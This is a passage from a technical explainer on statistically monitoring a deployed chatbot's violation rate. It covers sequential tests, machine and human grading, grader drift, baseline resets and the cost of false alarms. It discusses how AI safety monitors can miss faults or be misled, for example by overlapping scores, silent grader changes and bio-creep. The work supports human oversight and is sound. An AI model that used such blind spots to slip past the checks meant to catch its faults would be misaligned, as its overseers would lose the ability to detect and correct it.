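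However, the running average causes a serious delay. Suppose the chatbot's rate doubles from 1% to 2% after 100 quiet days. The average since launch takes 100 days after the change to reach 1.5% and 150 days to reach 1.6%, and the lower bound crosses 1.6% even later. The delay is proportional to the quiet period, so after a quiet year it would be about 18 months. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, the average never reaches 1.6%.

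A running average suits a promise about total harm, such as that no more than 1.5% of all answers since launch will break a rule, but it is a poor way to detect that a vendor changed the model last week. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that goes back to Lorden, which is to start a new test at every step and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the average number of steps before a false alarm (the ARL) is at least 100. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as a change-detection problem, and the expected delay is shorter when the shift raises the risk more.

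### Combining machine grades with human grades

Risk monitoring requires a correct grade for every output it uses, and human grading is expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct grades with many machine grades. In its simplest form, their estimate is

machine-graded rate in the large sample + (human-graded rate − machine-graded rate) in the small sample.

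Suppose people grade 1,000 of the chatbot's conversations a day, and a language model grades those and another 15,000. The model misses half of the violations, so it flags 0.5% of the large sample. In the small sample, it also flags 0.5%, while people flag 1.0%. Adding that difference of 0.5 percentage points to the model's rate in the large sample gives 1.0%, the true rate. The estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the model is at grading. A better model makes the estimate less noisy, which tightens the lower bound, so the alarm goes off sooner.

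The correction should also protect against an unannounced change to the machine grader, as long as the same version grades both samples each day, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The method does not protect against human graders changing their standards.

In their language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, as it answered questions from five benchmarks, including medical and common-sense ones. At each step, the monitor received one question with its correct answer and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers fed in harder questions that a larger model had answered incorrectly. The running risk passed the allowed level at about step 280. The method that used only the correct answers raised the alarm at about step 530. The combined method, which also used machine grades, raised it at about step 500, cutting the delay from about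 250 steps to 220.

The choice of grader made a larger difference. In a version that adjusts its reliance on the machine grades according to past data, the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest grader, a model with 3 billion parameters, and at step 450 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In trials without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target throughout. In a separate test on images, a method that used no correct answers never raised the alarm during the experiment, while the combined method raised it 160 steps after the risk had passed the limit.

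These delays would be longer in practice. The main settings allowed a 25% lifetime chance of a false alarm and allotted 20 of those 25 points to the lower bound on the running risk. By Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula, reducing those 20 points to 1 would nearly triple the detection time for a fault present from the start. The experiment also had only 200 quiet steps before the shift. Because the method tracks a running average, the same shift after 2,000 quiet steps would take about 800 steps, instead of 80, just to push the true average past the limit. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they aim to detect persistent degradation rather than momentary lapses.

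### When the bets are not fair

A *conformal test martingale* is an e-process that needs no baseline rate. It ranks each new score, such as the size of a model's error, among the earlier scores. If the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. A bettor who wagers on unusually high ranks then cannot expect to profit, and Ville's inequality applies.

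Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, show how badly this can fail. They studied models that forecast series such as electricity use and road traffic, together with a program that kept correcting the forecasts as new data arrived. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so two successive forecasts were scored on outcomes that shared 95 of their 96 values. One large surprise therefore affected 96 scores in a row, and the bettor could profit repeatedly from the same event.

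In a simulation where nothing changed, the researchers ran the monitor 60 times at α = 0.05, which should produce no more than three false alarms on average. Two or three runs gave a false alarm when each forecast had fresh outcomes, but 58 or 59 did when the outcomes overlapped. Scoring only every 96th forecast removed the overlap, and Han and colleagues proved that this restores the guaranteed limit on false alarms when the scoring rule is fixed and correct.

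The problem was harder to fix on real data, which contain cycles and long disturbances of their own. On five public datasets with no planted fault, all 135 monitored runs raised an alarm. With the correction program turned off, the errors of the unmodified forecasting models still set off the alarm in all 45 runs. E-detectors given the same ranks also raised alarms in all 405 undisturbed runs, even with a limit of 100,000. Restarting the bettors limits the wealth they lose in quiet periods, but it does not make the bets fair.

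Some false alarms did damage because an alarm made the system reset part of what it had learned. In 60 of 450 runs, the forecast errors then grew out of control, compared with one run without the reset. The correction program could also hide a real fault from its own monitor. After the researchers introduced a lasting change, an e-detector found it within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the unmodified model's errors, but in none when it monitored the corrected forecasts.

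Han and colleagues did not test chatbots, but the same mistake would be easy to make when monitoring one. If the company charts a seven-day average every day, successive values share six of their seven days. Scoring each conversation once would avoid this overlap. Even then, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* argues, exchangeability is hard to justify for a deployed language model, because document collections change and vendors update models. Weighted conformal monitoring can allow for some changes in traffic, but it requires its own assumptions.

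All of this is consistent with Ville's inequality, which holds whenever the bets are fair or unfavorable to the bettor. The methods differ in the assumptions they use to guarantee that condition. Conformal monitors assume exchangeability. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method assumes independent observations and losses within known limits, but it lets the distribution drift from day to day. The simple bet on the chatbot's violation rate assumes only that the rate, given the past, never exceeds the stated baseline.

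The company can secure much of that last condition by choosing at random which conversations to grade. If the sample is a small part of the day's traffic, each graded conversation's chance of being a violation is very close to the day's overall violation rate, even if a few users caused most of the violations. The remaining requirement is a baseline that no acceptable day exceeds. If the rate normally reaches 1.5% at weekends, the company should bet against 1.5%, not 1%. After a rise to 2%, a bet on 2% then takes about six days to reach 100, instead of a little over one.

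## Separating changes in users from changes in the model

A valid alarm means that the chatbot's violation rate has risen, but the company still does not know why. It needs to find the cause before responding, because going back to an older model will not help if the rise came from a change in users.

### A changing mix of users

Suppose 80% of the chatbot's conversations are with ordinary customers, for whom 0.5% break a rule, and 20% are with people testing its limits, for whom 3% do. The overall rate is

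0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.0%.

If the testers' share doubles to 40%, the overall rate becomes 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.5%, even though the chatbot responds to each group as before.

A change in the mix of users can also hide a fault in the model. Suppose an unannounced update raises both groups' rates by half, to 0.75% and 4.5%, in the same week that the testers' share falls from one in five to one in fifteen. The overall rate stays at 1.0%, so a chart of it would show no change.

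To separate the two causes, the company can measure the rate in each group and combine the rates using a fixed reference mix, whatever the day's actual mix:

standardized rate = sum over groups of (reference share × current rate).

With the 80/20 reference mix, the standardized rate stays at 1.0% in the first case, which suggests that the users changed, and rises to 1.5% in the second, which suggests that the model changed. Hospitals make a similar correction, called risk adjustment, for how ill their patients are.

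Reweighting adds noise when a group becomes rare. If one conversation in fifteen comes from a tester, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 67 tester conversations, and each has to count three times. The standard deviation of the daily standardized rate then rises from 0.31 to 0.46 percentage points. The company can avoid this by grading 800 customer conversations and 200 tester conversations every day, regardless of each group's share of traffic.

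It is safer to define groups by something the chatbot cannot influence, such as the country or the page where the conversation began. If the company identifies testers by their hostile messages and the chatbot becomes more irritating, angry customers will be counted as testers, and reweighting will make a change in the model look like a change in users. Reweighting also corrects only for differences that the company records. If the testers discover a better way to provoke the chatbot, their rate rises and the model appears to have changed.

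Separate tripwires for each group can catch faults that even a standardized average would dilute. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a drop in quality confined to one topic. At each of three sampling rates, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the drop, while one that tracked each topic separately did. As with any charts run together, each tripwire then needs a stricter limit.

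### When a traffic shift should still raise an alarm

At 100,000 conversations a day, a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% means 500 more rule-breaking answers each day, whether the users or the model changed. If only the users changed, the standardized rate would not show the increase, so the company also needs a tripwire on the raw rate. An alarm on the standardized rate is a reason to contact the vendor or return to an older version. If only the raw rate has risen, the company might strengthen its filters, restrict a feature that attracts abuse or hire more reviewers.

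A new population can also expose a weakness that the model always had. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If its patients become somewhat younger, the tool may well work better than before, since the training data include many young adults and their risk is easier to predict. If they become much older than the patients in the training data, its predictions may be unreliable even though neither the tool nor the disease has changed.

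WATCH tries to accept the first kind of shift and raise an alarm for the second. It extends the conformal test martingale from the previous section, in which a bettor profits if the model's new errors rank unusually among its earlier ones. WATCH adds a second bettor that looks only at the inputs. Once the second bettor's winnings show that the inputs have changed, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. It uses the classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and weights the earlier errors accordingly. If patients over 70 are now twice as common, the errors on earlier patients over 70 count double. Larger errors then no longer rank as unusual if the patients' ages explain them.

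Comparing the two bettors helps identify the cause. If only the input bettor wins, the shift is mild and the reweighting has accounted for it. If both win, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for reweighting to work. If only the main bettor wins, the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, as when a new strain of an infection is unusually severe in children. A silent update to the model should also produce this last pattern, but Prinster and colleagues did not test one.

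One experiment used a US survey of medical spending, with a benign change in the mix of cases after the first 500 of 3,000. The model's predicted ranges still contained the correct value at least 90% of the time, as intended. The unweighted monitor raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH narrowed the ranges and raised none. In another experiment, the researchers brightened some of the photographs a model had to classify. Slightly brightening fewer than half of them set off the unweighted monitor. WATCH raised an alarm only at the strongest setting, which left 30% of the images unaltered.

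WATCH also quickly detected changes in the relation between inputs and answers. On the survey data it needed 116 cases on average, against 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test at the same 1% lifetime chance of a false alarm. The gap was much smaller between versions that control the ARL instead, with WATCH taking 102 cases and the sequential test 111.

These results would not carry over directly to a chatbot. When inputs become harder, WATCH can widen the model's ranges so that they contain the correct value as often as before, but a chatbot has no ranges to widen. If the company applied the same reweighting to its violation rate, it would accept the rise from 1.0% to 1.5% as an expected result of the new mix. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that a new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in the fifth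 version of their paper, after finding that their original theorem was wrong without it. The correction does not affect their experiments, but order matters with a chatbot because a user's next message usually depends on the latest answer.

WATCH needs the correct answer for every case it uses, but those answers may arrive late or never. For these situations, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes comparing how much each input feature contributed to the model's predictions in the training data and in new data. This detected changes in model behavior more sensitively than comparing the data alone, but it does not establish that the predictions have become less accurate.

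### Probe sets

A probe set is a fixed collection of prompts that the company sends to the model repeatedly, so changes in user traffic cannot affect the result. It can also be more sensitive than live sampling, because the company can choose difficult prompts. Suppose the company runs 500 probes a night and 10% normally produce violations. That is 50 violations a night, with a standard deviation of at most 6.7. If a model change raises the rate by half, the count rises to 75, 3.7 standard deviations above normal. The same relative rise in the live sample, from 10 violations to 15, is only 1.6 standard deviations.

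A probe set covers only the problems its writers thought of. Prompts written in January will not include a trick that users discover in June, and single prompts will miss faults that appear only late in a long conversation. The company also cannot use the results to calculate how many users are affected, because only the company sends the probes. If it adds new prompts, it should run the old and new sets side by side for a while, because the two will have different baselines.

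Live metrics and probe sets therefore work best together. If the live rate rises and the probe result does not, the users have probably changed. If both rise, the model has probably changed, but a change in the grader could have the same effect, because the same grader usually scores both the live sample and the probes.

### When the grader changes

The simplest protection is to freeze the grader. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the same weights and scoring instructions for years. If it rents the grader from a vendor, it can ask for a dated version, but the vendor will eventually withdraw it.

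When the company has to replace the grader, it can have the new one score stored outputs. Suppose the old grader marked 300 of last month's 30,000 conversations and the new one marks 150 of the same conversations. The whole difference is due to the grader, and the baseline under the new grader is 0.5%. People still have to label some of the conversations to find out which grader is right.

When the grading model changes, resetting the average does not always make old and new scores comparable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of several models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the larger set of proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on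 strong ones, so no single correction could make their scores comparable. The newer of two Mistral models gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the new grader has only shifted the average score, the company can recalibrate the scores. If it ranks the outputs in a different order, the company should re-score the old outputs or keep the old grader. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the company should not use it. They propose running about 200 test calls before the switch to diagnose the change, and rejecting any grader that gives more than half of the outputs the same score. They chose these thresholds by convention. Recalibration can leave many disagreements even where the diagnosis calls for it. The two GPT versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of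 the cut-off before recalibration and 19% after.

An unannounced change of grader is harder to handle, because nobody knows when to re-score. Li mixes human-labeled examples into the items the grader scores each day and runs an e-process on the gap between its scores and the human ones. The examples never change, so neither the users nor the product can affect the gap. If the e-process raises an alarm before the main alarm, or soon enough after it, Li attributes the change to the grader, and otherwise to the product.

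In Li's experiments, each stream had 1,200 answers, and any change came after the first 300. The grader re-scored one of 200 human-labeled examples after every fifth answer. Changing the grader from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash made the scores slightly more lenient, and the monitor detected this in all 60 runs on assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. When the grader had only 50 examples and re-scored one after every twentieth answer, the monitor detected the change in four of 60 runs on each type of text. A common significance test, repeated on a rolling window, gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistants' answers that had no change.

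A lenient grader could not have made the product look worse, so Li also gave the original grader stricter instructions. When the monitor allowed up to 50 answers for the grader alarm to go off, it wrongly flagged the product in 10 of 60 runs. Allowing up to 300 answers reduced this to three runs. Re-scoring the human-labeled examples has to reveal a change in the grader about as fast as the main monitor reacts to the distorted scores, so a company that speeds up its main monitor should also re-score the examples more often.

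The chatbot company would need to choose its examples deliberately, for instance 100 confirmed violations and 100 acceptable answers. If the grader began to miss half of all violations, this set would show it almost immediately. A random sample of 200 conversations would contain only about two violations, far too few to detect the change.

The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of alarms.

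| Live violation rate | Probe set | Human-labeled examples | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Traffic shift, or a model change that the probes do not cover |
| No alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Model change hidden by a milder mix, or limited to requests that users rarely make |
| Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Model change |
| Alarm or no alarm | Alarm or no alarm | Alarm | Grader change, possibly together with another change |

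In the first row, if the standardized rate has risen as much as the raw rate, a change in the recorded mix cannot be the explanation. In the last row, the company has to correct the grades before it can judge the model. It should also allow for the different speeds of the three monitors, since the first to react does not necessarily indicate the cause.

### Frozen, rolling and paired baselines

Suppose the violation rate grows by 2% a week, from 1% to 1.02%, then to 1.04%. After a year it will be 1.02⁵² ≈ 2.8 times as high. A rolling baseline that averages the previous four weeks stays about 5% below the latest figure. Chance alone gives a typical weekly count of 70 marked conversations a standard deviation of 12%, so comparing each week with the rolling baseline would show almost nothing all year. With the baseline frozen at 1%, the earlier weekly chart, with its limit of 95, would most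 likely raise an alarm within three months.

The company can use the rolling baseline to detect sudden changes and the frozen one to detect slow ones. If it compares both the raw rate and the standardized rate with the frozen baseline, it won't mistake a lasting change in the users for a decline in the model.

A *paired baseline* compares two versions of a model on the same inputs, which removes the effect of the mix. Suppose the old version breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 cases and the new version in 15. If the cases come from two separate samples, the difference of five is only one standard deviation. If both versions run on the same 1,000 inputs, nine inputs might produce violations under both versions, one under only the old version and six under only the new one. The nine shared violations cancel out, and with seven left, the difference of five is 1.9 standard deviations.

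Pairing requires access to both versions, or at least to stored answers from the old one. It works best on the first message of a conversation, because users wrote their later messages in reply to the old version's answers. Each comparison also covers only one version change, so a series of small declines can pass every comparison.

### Resetting the baseline after an intended update

Some updates are supposed to change the metric. If the company makes the chatbot more talkative and accepts a violation rate of 1.2% as a result, the old baseline of 1% will keep producing unwanted alarms. A new baseline would move the daily limit from 20 to 23. But with each reset, the company risks also accepting whatever else has gone wrong since the last one.

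If each new drug needs only to be "not much worse" than the latest approved one, a series of approvals can lead to a drug that is much worse than the first. Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applies the idea to algorithms that their makers update repeatedly. If each update to the chatbot is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the violation rate, ten updates can double it from 1% to 2%.

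Feng and colleagues describe two simple policies. One compares every update with the original model, which limits the total decline but allows the maker to lose all the improvements made since then. The other compares each update with the current model, which encourages progress but lets small losses accumulate. Both approve some bad updates by chance, and more tests lead to more of these mistakes. In simulations, bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approved updates, was common under policies that didn't control the error rate. Policies that spread a limited probability of error across the whole series of updates kept bio-creep under control and still approved most of the useful updates. The simulations assumed that the patients and the data source stayed the same, so a company with changing users would need to standardize its rates first.

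It also matters who approves a reset. Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may change a product for financial reasons, for example because competitors struggle to compare their products with a moving benchmark. Under a plan that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 2019, a manufacturer would submit its expected changes and its procedure for approving them to the agency in advance. Once the agency approved both, the manufacturer could release updates that followed the procedure without seeking further approval. Inside a company, someone outside the team that wants to release the update could take the agency's role. That person could require a known and intended cause, a check of the grader against human labels, and a paired comparison of the old and new versions. The company should also keep the old baseline on the chart so that later reviewers can see the total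 movement.

Even a careful reviewer may accept one small decline after another, so the company also needs an absolute limit that no reset can move, such as violations in 2% of all conversations. This limit should apply to the raw rate, because it concerns harm to users. The rate should be measured with human grades, or with machine grades corrected by them. If a new machine grader missed half of the violations, a 2% limit would allow a true rate of 4%. Changing the limit should require a separate decision by people more senior than those who approve resets, because otherwise people will probably change it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

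### One alarm across many updates

Resetting a sequential test normally discards the evidence it has collected, so a company that updates its model every few weeks might never collect enough to raise an alarm. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) shows how one e-process can continue through any number of updates.

They study a service that answers each question with a list of candidate answers. A miss is a list that omits the correct one. Before a new version goes into use, the operator draws fresh questions with known answers and calculates an *allowance*, an upper bound on the version's miss rate that is correct with high probability. A bettor then wagers that the service misses more often than its allowance. After each question the bettor's wealth changes by the factor

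1 + λ(M − b),

where M is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, b is the allowance, and λ is the stake. If the true miss rate is no higher than b, this factor averages at most 1, whichever version is running. The operator can therefore replace the model between questions without giving the bettor an advantage, provided that both the allowance and the stake are fixed before the next question arrives.

The remaining risk is that an allowance is too low by chance. With 100 updates and a 5% risk at each, the probability that at least one allowance is too low would be more than 99%. Dubey and Huo instead divide a single risk budget among all the updates, including those the operator tests and discards. They prove that the lifetime probability of a false alarm is at most the bettor's error budget plus the calibration budget. If each budget is 2.5%, that limit is 5%, however many updates there are.

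This guarantee fails if the operator uses the same questions to choose the best candidate and to calculate its allowance, because the winner will have scored well partly by luck. It also fails if the operator keeps the old model's score threshold for a new model. When Dubey and Huo replaced a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 0.5 billion, the old threshold led to a miss rate of 15.4%, against a target of 10%. A new threshold kept the rate at 8.9%.

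They also replayed the larger model's answers to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and switched to a single subject after 500 questions. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs where a separate audit had judged the switch harmful. It raised no alarms in the 222 runs where the switch was harmless or did not occur. However, the quiet period was short, and every question had a known correct answer.

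The allowance can be much looser than the target. In the model swap, 100 fresh questions and a target of 10% gave an allowance of 17.5%, so a rise to 15% would not count as a fault. Larger samples would reduce the gap. If the chatbot company graded 3,000 new conversations and found 30 violations (1%), its 95% upper bound would be about 1.4%.

The method does not prevent bio-creep by itself when the company applies it to violations. Dubey and Huo's service can keep a weaker model near its target by returning longer lists, but a chatbot has no such adjustment, so a worse version would receive a higher allowance. The company can stop the creep at its absolute limit by refusing to release any version whose allowance is above 2%.

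### Declaring beforehand what an update may change

An update can change many individual answers without changing the average. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) ask developers to declare before training which inputs an update should affect, a set they call the *declared change envelope*. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can change the envelope afterwards. The old and new versions then receive the same traffic, and every changed decision outside the envelope counts as *leakage*. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it only compares the two versions' decisions.

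An anytime-valid test can certify that leakage is below a chosen tolerance. If an update changes no decisions outside the region, 172 inputs are enough to certify leakage below 2% at the 5% error level. If it changes any of those decisions, the test needs more inputs.

Ordinary updates did badly on this test. Usama and Qadir trained Qwen2.5-7B further on medical questions, which they also declared as the region. The update changed 22% of the decisions inside the region, but also 9.9% of those outside it. Accuracy outside the region rose by only 1.1 points, because most changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right canceled out. A tripwire on average accuracy would have missed nearly all of these changes outside the region. Another update taught the model to file science news under business, and about 90% of the decisions it changed were outside news classification.

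Adding a training penalty for departing from the old model's answers on unlabeled prompts in the same format reduced leakage. A moderate penalty cut it from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical update and from 21.8% to 1.6% for the news update. Six such updates on two models were certified at a 5% tolerance after 200 to 1,750 inputs. On Qwen, the stronger penalty that gave the best certificate also removed part of the small medical improvement.

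The certificates also limit creep, because the total change outside all the declared regions cannot exceed the sum of the leakages. After four ordinary updates to the Qwen model, 19% of decisions outside those regions differed from the original model's, compared with 4.3% after four updates with the penalty. At 5% leakage per update, however, the sum reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer limits the total change. An average over all traffic can also hide a large change in one part of it. One update that altered factual knowledge leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of the answers to questions about closely related facts.

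According to Usama and Qadir, the EU's AI Act and the FDA's current rules both make some allowance for changes that a developer specified in advance. Their method could supply evidence that an update stayed within such a plan, but so far only for short, definite decisions. Processing the same requests in different batches slightly alters a model's arithmetic. Across six unchanged models, these differences in batching changed 0.4% to 1.2% of multiple-choice decisions. In open-ended chat, they changed the substance of 11% of one model's answers and 21% of another's, and the method did not certify any update.

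The chatbot company could compare versions on a definite decision about each answer, such as whether the grader marks a violation. A 5% tolerance would still be far too loose, because if the changed decisions were all new violations, the violation rate outside the declared region could rise from 1% to nearly 6% without breaching the certificate. For rare violations, the company would have to certify a much smaller tolerance, after checking how often the unchanged model's decisions differ on repeated runs of the same prompts.

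## Choosing the number from costs, base rates and alarm budgets

The chatbot company has so far taken its limits from convention, such as three standard deviations, or chosen them to match another chart's false-alarm rate. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes a similar habit in finance, where companies treat a population stability index above 0.2 as a significant shift. The index measures how far a distribution has moved from its earlier shape, but the figure of 0.2 has no theoretical basis and no known error rate. A company can instead derive a limit from the costs of its mistakes:

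1. Name the smallest change that matters.
2. Price a false alarm and a day of undetected harm.
3. Estimate how often real changes occur.
4. Set an affordable rate of false alarms.
5. Compute the limit that gives this rate.
6. Check the detection delay at that limit. If it is too long, grade more conversations or find a cheaper first response.

### Pricing the two mistakes

The first step matters because an alarm can be correct and still useless. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). Among the alarms they checked, 168 correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but 93% of these episodes were too short to need treatment.

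Suppose the chatbot company decides that the smallest rise in violations that matters is from 1% to 1.5%, which adds 500 violations a day. If each one costs $30 in complaints and staff time, a day of undetected harm costs $15,000. Without an alarm, the company would learn of the fault from customers after about 30 days, so a missed change costs $450,000. A false alarm costs $50,000, because the company goes back to an older, less capable model for several days.

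Let p be the probability that a harmful change has occurred. If the company acts, its expected loss from a false alarm is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does nothing, its expected loss from a missed change is p × C_missed. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

With these costs the cutoff is 50,000/500,000, or 10%.

Because real changes are rare, even a 10% probability of change requires strong evidence. The field monitoring described in the next section suggests a rate of about 0.86 changes a year, which makes the odds against a change on any given day about 423 to 1. A probability of 10% means odds of 9 to 1 against, so the day's data must be about 47 times (423/9) as probable if the model has changed as if it hasn't. A count of 22 marked conversations is enough, while a count of 20, the old daily limit, gives a ratio of only 23 and a probability of about 5%. If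 only one change in five is harmful, the required ratio rises to about 236. There is no record from which to estimate the rate of catastrophes that have never happened.

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real events are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, calls ignoring this rarity the base-rate fallacy. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites an extreme case, a computer security center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% came from real attacks. Another 49% were triggered by activity that matched the intended pattern but had a legitimate business reason.

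### Waiting for more evidence

The 10% rule treats each day separately and covers only one size of fault. It also assumes the company must act now or lose the whole $450,000, even though it could check again tomorrow.

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a version of the problem that includes waiting in the 1960s. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain that he gave the change the same small chance, ρ, of starting on each day if it had not yet started. He then looked for the rule that minimizes the probability of a false alarm plus a charge for each day of delay. The best rule raises the alarm when the probability that a change has already happened passes a fixed threshold. The company can update the odds of a change every evening:

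new odds = L × (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ),

where L is the day's likelihood ratio. Take the five daily counts from the CUSUM example: 14, 11, 17, 16 and 18. If the company starts out certain that nothing has changed, the probability of a change goes to 0.5%, 0.4%, 4%, 17% and then 68%.

A 10% threshold would raise the alarm on the fourth day, which is too early given these costs. With the probability at 17%, acting immediately has an expected false-alarm cost of about $41,000, while waiting one more day has an expected harm of $2,600. A 10% threshold also guarantees only that at least a tenth of alarms are real. The best threshold is much higher, and finding it usually requires a numerical search.

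Shiryaev's penalty is the same for every day of delay, but some harms compound. Halme and Koivunen describe H. Vincent Poor's result that when the penalty grows exponentially with delay, the best chart is a slightly modified CUSUM that adds a constant to each day's evidence. If each day of a fault does 10% more harm than the last, the constant is log 1.1. For the chatbot, this adds about as much evidence each day as a quarter of a marked conversation.

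### From costs to a limit

The same prices also give a limit for an ordinary CUSUM. Its expected cost per day is

C_false / ARL + r × c × delay,

where r is the daily rate of real changes and c is the cost of a day of harm. Since the delay grows roughly as log(ARL)/I, with I the evidence that a day provides after the change, the cost is lowest when

ARL = C_false × I / (r × c).

For the chatbot this is 50,000 × 1.09 / (0.00236 × 15,000), or about 1,540 days, so the company should accept a false alarm about once every four years. The table shows what several limits would cost.

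| Chart | Mean days between false alarms | Mean days to detect a rise to 1.5% | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit of 20 | 304 | 8.1 | $165,000 |
| CUSUM, h = 12 | about 350 | 4.6 | $111,000 |
| CUSUM, h = 16 | about 1,470 | 5.9 | $89,000 |
| CUSUM, h = 20 | about 6,100 | 7.3 | $97,000 |

With h = 16, about three alarms in four would be real. The inputs can be rough estimates, because doubling any one of the costs or the rate of changes moves the best limit by only about two conversations. The choice of chart matters more, since the daily limit costs nearly twice as much as the best CUSUM.

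The last step is to decide whether a delay of 5.9 days, which means about 3,000 extra violations, is acceptable. If it isn't, lowering the limit is a poor remedy, because h = 12 shortens the delay by little more than a day and quadruples the false alarms. Grading 4,000 conversations a day instead of 1,000 would cut the delay to about two days.

Staff time also limits the alarm rate. An *alarm budget* is the number of alarms that the staff can investigate properly in a year. If an investigation takes two working days and the team can spare 24 days a year, the budget is 12 alarms, including those for real changes. A single metric that gives a false alarm every four years fits easily within that budget, but a large set of such metrics may not.

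### Two hundred metrics

Suppose the company charts 200 metrics every day, covering different rules, topics and languages, and gives each a one-sided limit of three standard deviations. A bell-shaped metric passes that limit by chance on 0.135% of days. The expected number of false alarms is therefore

200 × 365 × 0.00135 ≈ 99 a year,

or about two a week, compared with less than one real change.

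One way to reduce false alarms is to raise every limit. To have one false alarm a year across all 200 metrics, the company must raise each limit from 3 to about 4.2 standard deviations. The mean delay in detecting a rise of 1.5 standard deviations on a Shewhart chart then increases from 15 days to about 280. A CUSUM can achieve the same reduction in false alarms with about four extra days of delay. The company can also divide the false-alarm budget unequally. Giving the chatbot's violation rate a tenth of the budget instead of all of it adds about two days to its detection delay.

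Another remedy is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no set of charts with a finite ARL can control this rate for a company that acts on the first alarm. If nothing has changed, the first alarm will still come eventually, and every change it reports will be false. Halme and Koivunen note that methods that keep the rate low forever have limits that rise over time, so they are slow to detect late changes.

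Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. A company that accepts a 5% false discovery rate over 400 days is allowed 0.05/400, or 0.000125, per day. It runs an e-detector on each metric and ranks their values. With 100 metrics, if only one e-detector is high, it must reach 100/0.000125, or 800,000, before the company reports a change in that metric. If ten are high together, each needs to reach only 80,000.

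In their simulation, ten of 100 metrics rose by half a standard deviation. Separate charts with no correction for the number of metrics took 61 observations on average to identify eight of the ten, but they gave a false alarm in 97% of runs without a change. Setting equally strict limits on every metric cut false alarms to 3% of those runs but took 104 observations. The ranking method had the same false alarm rate and took 85. Its advantage grew when 50 metrics changed, as it took 77 observations and the equal limits took 112. An older method holds the false discovery rate at 5% on any date fixed in advance, but when the user acted on its first report, it gave a false alarm in 91% of runs without a change.

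The company can also choose a few primary metrics and consult the rest only after an alarm. Five metrics at three standard deviations give about 2.5 false alarms a year, without delaying detection on those five. But a fault that affects only the other 195 could last until somebody happens to look. One of the five could be a pooled chart that adds up evidence from all 200. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that pooled detectors usually raise the alarm sooner than methods that must also identify the changed metrics, especially when many change at once. A pooled chart would therefore suit a vendor update that shifts many behaviors slightly. Natural choices for the other four are the raw violation rate, the standardized rate, the probe set and the check on the grader.

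### What false alarms do to people

The $50,000 price leaves out how a false alarm affects people's response to the next one. The best measurements come from hospitals. Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day and found that 88.8% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that specialists checked were false.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Nurses outside the room took longer to respond to a potentially critical alarm when the same patient had set off more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the modeled response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On a general ward, the times were 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes.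 The study was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness, so the alarms may not have caused all of the delay.

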